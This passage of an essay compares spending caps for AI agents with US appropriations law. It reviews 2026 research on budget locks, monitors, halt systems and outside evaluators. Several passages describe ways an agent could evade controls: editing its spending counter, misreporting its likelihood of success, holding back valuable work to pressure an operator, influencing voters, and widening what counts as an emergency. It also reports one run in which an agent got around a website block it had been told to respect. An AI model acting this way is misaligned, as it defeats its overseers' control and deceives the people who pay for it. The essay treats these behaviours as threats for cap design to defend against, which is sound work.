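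The safe arrangements also have drawbacks. Two calls would have fit within 60 units, but the lock allowed only one because it reserved more units than a call used. Equal shares of 20 units were too small for any agent to start. Agencies have the same problem when they divide an appropriation into many small allotments.

Reserving the cost before a call also matters for a single agent. In another test, Khan set a cap of 2,000 units for an agent that kept retrying a task. Five common controls, which either limited the number of steps or checked the cost after each call, let the agent overspend in all 30 runs. A control that reserved the estimated cost before each call never let it overspend. By default, though, this control reserved about four to six times the actual cost, so it could reject work that the budget would have covered.

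### Carelessness and intent

These studies show agents, and the software around them, failing to track how much they had used, but they do not test agents that want more resources. Many of the overruns in Khan's catalogue came from ordinary programming errors by the software's developers. The agents in the program-repair experiment could do little except submit another program, so they had no obvious way to increase their budget.

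An agent that is careless and one that deliberately seeks more tokens can overspend by the same amount, but they require different tests. A lock that stops three sub-agents from overspending by accident may not stop an agent that can edit the counter or use another account. Stopping a run when the model predicts failure also depends on honest reporting, because an agent trying to continue could always report that success was likely.

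An agent could also try to make the operator raise the cap. In Avilla's demonstration, the agent had not written anything when the platform paused it, so the operator had to pay more or do without the report. Nothing suggests that the agent planned this, but an agent that wanted more money could leave the valuable part of its work until last. The operator would then be in the same position as Congress facing a coercive deficiency.

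One run by Sonthalia and colleagues comes closer to deliberate evasion, though it did not involve a budget. The researchers blocked websites that might give away the answers and told agents not to try to get around a block. When an agent using GLM 5.3 Flash found one site blocked, it went to another and downloaded a detector trained partly on the test's data. The researchers discarded the run and repeated it with a longer list of blocked sites. They found no other such case in 60 runs, and this one does not show that the agent would have evaded a spending cap.

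## Designing an outside cap for AI units

A cap has to hold against agents that lose count and against agents that look for more money. Congress faced both problems with its departments, and most of the rules it developed can be turned into software. Four proposals from 2026 already contain parts of such a design:

- Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give each agent a written budget for tokens, tool calls, time and money.
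- Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe software that limits how often and how long an agent may try a task.
- Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, let the people an agent affects vote on whether it receives computing power.
- Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, limits how much an agent may owe according to how reliably it passes tests.

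The table sets out a cap for AI units. Each comparison with appropriations law is an inference, and so are some of the rules for AI units.

| Function | Rule for AI units | Who proposes it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Someone the units do not control sets a monthly amount | Ye and Tan, Chandra and colleagues |
| Sub-limits | The units' limits add up to no more than the total | Ye and Tan |
| Purpose | Each unit can use only approved tools and suppliers | Ye and Tan for tools; inference for suppliers |
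| Reservation | Software deducts the most a purchase could cost before the unit commits to it | Khan for model calls; inference for contracts |
| Transfers | Only the person who issued the limits can move money between units | Inference |
| Gifts and earnings | Income goes to the firm and does not raise the unit's limit | Inference |
| Stopping | A unit without money may only close down or finish listed emergency work | Bhardwaj and colleagues for closing down; inference for emergencies |
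| Audit | Someone outside the company can check the records | Bhardwaj and colleagues for records an outsider can check; inference for the auditor |
| Responsibility | A named person answers for each unit | Inference |

### One month with five AI units

Suppose a publishing firm runs five AI units. Its finance director gives them $10,000 for March to cover tokens, tools and purchases, and the engineers who run the units cannot change that amount. The director holds back $1,000, in line with the reserve of 10 to 15 percent that Ye and Tan suggest, and divides the rest. By March 20 the accounts look like this:

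| Unit | Limit | Committed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $2,500 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Coding | $2,500 | $2,430 | $70 |
| Sales | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Purchasing | $2,000 | $1,400 | $600 |
| Support | $500 | $200 | $300 |
| Reserve | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** | **$7,030** | **$2,970** |

Research now tries to give two sub-agents work and $800 each. The software refuses because $1,600 is more than the $1,000 Research has left. Research can give them $500 each, which immediately reduces its own balance to zero. If the software deducted money only when the sub-agents spent it, each sub-agent's $800 would pass a check against the same $1,000. Baxi would also record the delegation and make the delegating agent liable for its sub-agents' violations.

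Sales earns $1,200 by selling a market report. The money goes into the firm's general account, and Sales still has nothing left to spend. The same rule applies if a customer offers to pay one of the unit's suppliers directly, or if a supplier offers free computing credit. The drawback is that Sales may have to pass up a purchase that would have paid for itself. The director, not the unit, decides whether a profitable unit gets more money.

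Purchasing tries to sign a $900 photo license on March 20, with payment on April 15. The software counts the price at signing and blocks the contract because the unit has only $600 left. The director can release $300 from the reserve before the unit signs, or the unit can wait for April's money. If the software counted only payments, the contract would go through in March and commit $900 of April's money in advance. The software would also block a contract with no maximum price, whatever the balance. Baxi's ceiling also covers unpaid commitments, since it applies to the total penalties an agent would owe if it failed on every contract it holds.

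Coding asks Support for its unused $300. The software rejects the transfer because Support may get a rush of customers in the last week. The director has set aside $50 of Coding's remaining $70 for closing down, which leaves $20 for work. Coding's next model call could cost $35, so the unit has to stop. It spends the $50 on saving its files and writing a handover note.

The next table compares the month's commitments with and without these rules. It assumes that the director released the $300 for the license, and that without the rules each unit would have done what it tried to do and Sales would have spent its earnings.

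| Unit | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3,100 | $2,500 |
| Coding | $2,800 | $2,480 |
| Sales | $2,700 | $1,500 |
| Purchasing | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| Support | $200 | $200 |
| **Total** | **$11,100** | **$8,980** |

Without the rules, the firm's bank balance would not show the excess. The firm would have paid only $10,200 by March 31, because the license is not due until April. It would also have received $1,200 from the report, so the balance would have fallen by $9,000. Anyone watching the balance would think the units had $1,000 left, when they had exceeded the cap by $1,100.

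### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

Ye and Tan describe a team of engineers that ran a four-agent research system in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out when it received a $47,000 bill. It had set no budget and could not track the cost as it rose.

The paper calls enforcement cooperative when an operator only tells an agent its budget, and structural when a separate monitor adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent at the limit. It describes cooperative enforcement as best effort only.

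Structural enforcement has a gap too. The monitor can count a call's tokens only when the call ends, so a call that exceeds the limit still finishes, as in Avilla's demonstration. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, three agents researched and wrote up 50 topics. The agents' limits never added up to more than the overall budget of 100,000 tokens, but one agent with a limit of 40,000 used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan count this as a success for enforcement, and the monitor did stop a runaway agent, but a federal official who exceeded an allotment by 40 percent would have violated the Antideficiency Act.

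A firm can narrow the gap by limiting the length of each reply before the call begins. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and a unit has $0.20 left. Reading a record of 10,000 tokens costs $0.10, so the software can allow a reply of at most 2,000 tokens, which would cost the remaining $0.10. The unit cannot overspend on that call, though its answer may be cut off. Ye and Tan list this method but still describe cost ceilings as only approximately enforceable. They want providers to let customers reserve tokens and cancel a reply partway through.

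Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to tell which control reduces token use. Agents wrote and revised code for 70 programming problems, either with a budget of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, or with no token limit and six rounds. The limits cut average use by 90 percent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But agents with the budget used only 7 percent of it on average, so the token cap can rarely have stopped them. The lower limit on rounds and the reminders about the budget probably caused most of the reduction.

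### Testing whether anything enforces the limit

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a limit can appear in every configuration file and still do nothing. Their catalogue contained 69 automated tasks, each with a declared maximum running time. The software loaded this limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterward, but checked it only before each attempt, so an attempt already under way could exceed it. One task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300 and stopped only because another part of the software had a default limit of 300 seconds, which nobody had chosen for that task.

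Because the software had not enforced the time limits, nobody had noticed that most were too short. In 65 of the 69 tasks, the declared limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The demonstration program used for testing needed about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so testing did not reveal the problem. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per attempt, so once the software enforced the limits, a typical one would have run out of time during its second attempt.

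Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask of every declared limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If no test fails, the limit is only a label. When they removed the enforcement from their repaired software, a task with a two-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds and the test failed, as it should. The publishing firm could run the same check by disabling the reservation step in a copy of its system and seeing whether the $900 license goes through. The Department of Housing and Urban Development might have failed such a test, because it had no procedure for tracking the $5,000 limit on its secretary's office.

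They also show why limits on each unit need an overall limit too. If a writing step and a checking step can send work back to each other, and each return restores both steps' full number of attempts, the work never ends even though each step stays within its own limit. A single counter that limits returns across the whole system, and that nothing can reset, prevents this. The maximum number of attempts is the sum of the steps' limits multiplied by one more than the number of returns allowed. With three steps of four attempts each and two returns, the firm can calculate before starting that the maximum is 12 × 3, or 36.

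Like Coding's $50, their allowance for closing down comes out of the limit instead of being added to it. If it were added, the real limit would be the stated limit plus the closing time. Their design makes an exception for the program that checks the agent's work, which may finish after the time runs out. Their settings let that program take as long as the whole limit, so a task limited to 120 seconds could last 240.

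An outside auditor needs records that the unit and its operators cannot rewrite undetected. In this system, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every fingerprint, so the auditor has to keep a copy of the latest one somewhere the firm cannot reach.

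### Outside the agent, the team or the company

An enforcer can be outside the agent, outside the team that runs it, or outside the company. The table places some real arrangements and one proposal on this scale.

| Arrangement | Outside the agent? | Outside the team? | Outside the company? | Who can lift or end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown shown to the agent | No | No | No | The agent can ignore it |
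| Monitor run by the agent's engineers | Yes | No | No | The team |
| AI provider's spending cap | Yes | Yes | The count is, the limit is not | The customer |
| OpenAI's central halt system | Yes | Yes | No | OpenAI |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it cannot stop anything | Anthropic |
| Compute license signed by a regulator (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The regulator |

When a provider enforces a spending cap, it keeps the count, so a customer's agent cannot edit it. But the cap is weak because the customer chooses it and can raise it at any time, as the operator did in Avilla's demonstration, and the provider earns more when that happens. A company can strengthen the cap by giving only its finance department access to the setting.

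In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that can stop any model job the company runs for research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains the steps. Monitoring software sends the system the identity of a job that should stop. When the job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because this software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If the system fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again.

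OpenAI built this system for safety and security, but the same check could also compare a job's balance with the cost of its next request. A 35-second delay would be too long for purchases, since an agent could place many orders in that time. The system is outside each research team but inside the company, so it resembles OMB more than GAO. It can stop a team that breaks the company's rules, but it can't prevent the company from dropping those rules.

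OpenAI's own safety policy commits the company to halt further development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of risk, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have reached that level, and noted that the policy is voluntary. In August the company said it was rewriting the policy (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It also tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, so it was not simply escaping the limit. But OpenAI decided both what the limit meant and when to change it, as Congress did with its deficit targets in the 1980s.

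METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is outside the companies it examines. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

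The power to remove material mattered within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had removed evidence, and describe in general terms what was removed, but readers cannot check the reasoning that depends on the missing evidence.

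In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR's staff are too close socially to people at AI companies to be independent auditors. The point about authority is hard to dispute. GAO cannot stop a payment either, but a statute establishes its role, so an agency that dislikes its findings cannot end it. METR's access still helps to detect problems. Anthropic invited METR to assess risk, not to audit budgets, but an evaluator with similar access could check whether a company's spending caps work.

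### Releasing computing power by vote

Chandra and colleagues propose a stronger form of outside control, in which an agent stops unless people outside it renew its permission. Their proposal is a formal model with mathematical proofs, not a system in use. It works in fixed periods:

1. A safety authority sets the most computing power the agent may ever receive.
2. The company that runs the agent posts a bond, a sum it will lose if the agent causes harm that an independent process confirms.
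3. People affected by the agent contribute a special voting currency for or against it.
4. If support exceeds opposition by a large enough margin, the agent receives a license for a stated amount of computing power, up to the safety authority's maximum.
5. The agent's chips stop running it when it uses up that amount or the license expires.

The count favors broad support over large contributions. For each side, it adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100. One opponent who gives 36 units has a strength of 6², or 36. The supporters win by 64, although they gave only 20 units in total. The agent needs a wider margin to start than to continue, so small changes in opinion do not keep switching it on and off.

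More support can release more computing power to the agent, but no vote can raise the maximum set by the safety authority. The agent has no voting currency, so it cannot vote to renew itself. If its supporters do nothing, the agent stops, as with a lapse in appropriations, so opponents do not have to organize in time to stop it.

This method of counting depends on verifying that each voter is a different person. If the opponent split the 36 units among four false names, the opposition's strength would rise to (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)², or 144, and it would win. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. They say the central unsolved problem is how to stop the agent from influencing the voters. Congress has tried to prevent something similar, which is why GAO objected when the Agriculture Department used public money to urge people to lobby lawmakers.

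They would not use votes where an agent could do irreversible harm. They think the system suits an agent that, for example, allocates a town's electricity, because the people affected are easy to identify and can tell whether the supply stayed on. The publishing firm would gain little from a public vote, but it could use the expiring license and have each unit's permission end on the last day of the month.

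### Where the comparison with agencies fails

The Antideficiency Act can make signing a contract an offense, but it cannot stop an official from signing. Software can refuse the transaction, which is an advantage because officials have rarely been punished under the Act. However, the software can block only transactions that go through it. If Purchasing promises a supplier $900 by email and the supplier can hold the firm to that promise, the software's refusal comes too late. To prevent this, the firm would have to tell suppliers that it honors only orders with its digital signature, and let only the finance software issue that signature.

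Software is also better at enforcing amounts and dates than purposes. Chandra and colleagues similarly write that hardware can prove which model ran and how much computing power it used, but people have to judge whether the result was harmful. A program can confirm that a license costs $900, but not that the firm needs the photographs. A list of approved suppliers helps, but an agent can waste money at one of them. For large or unusual purchases, a person would still have to apply something like GAO's necessary-expense test.

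Ye and Tan rule out penalties for agents, which usually exist for a single task. They would halt the agent and attribute the failure to how the orchestrator, or coordinating agent, divided the budget. If the orchestrator is also software, there is still nobody to discipline. The publishing firm should therefore name an engineer for each unit and make the finance director answerable for the total. Each engineer needs the power to stop the unit, or the firm would be blaming people for spending they could not prevent. A bond puts pressure on the whole company, and would probably work better on a private company than a fine does on a public agency, because the company's owners lose the money.

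Whoever controls the enforcer can lift the cap. In the Resourced Authority model, that is the holder of the key that signs the licenses. In the publishing firm, it is the finance director, whom the chief executive can overrule. Requiring several people to sign an increase makes a quiet change harder, but if they all work for the firm, the firm still controls its own cap. Firms would also have to decide how quickly to approve increases, whether to build the meter into the chips, whether to adjust limits to an agent's record, and how to count any cryptocurrency the agent holds.

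A sudden stop can also do harm. If a central system refuses every request when it breaks down, all five units would halt at once, including Support in the middle of helping a customer. Chandra and colleagues recommend a pause followed by a review instead of an instant shutdown. Bhardwaj and colleagues let an agent write a handover note when it reaches a limit, but allow no extra time when an operator pulls the emergency switch. This distinction seems sensible because an agent that has run out of money is usually harmless, while one stopped in an emergency may be doing damage.

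The allowance for closing down also makes the cap easier to enforce. If Coding stopped without saving its files, the firm could lose most of a $2,500 project, and the director would be tempted to pay for a few more days. With the work saved, the director can refuse and let the unit resume in April. Some jobs, such as moving customer records from one database to another, cannot be stopped safely. The firm should list those jobs in advance and set a maximum cost for finishing each one. During government shutdowns, agencies have stretched "protection" of property to cover routine office work, and an agent that could decide what counts as an emergency might do the same.
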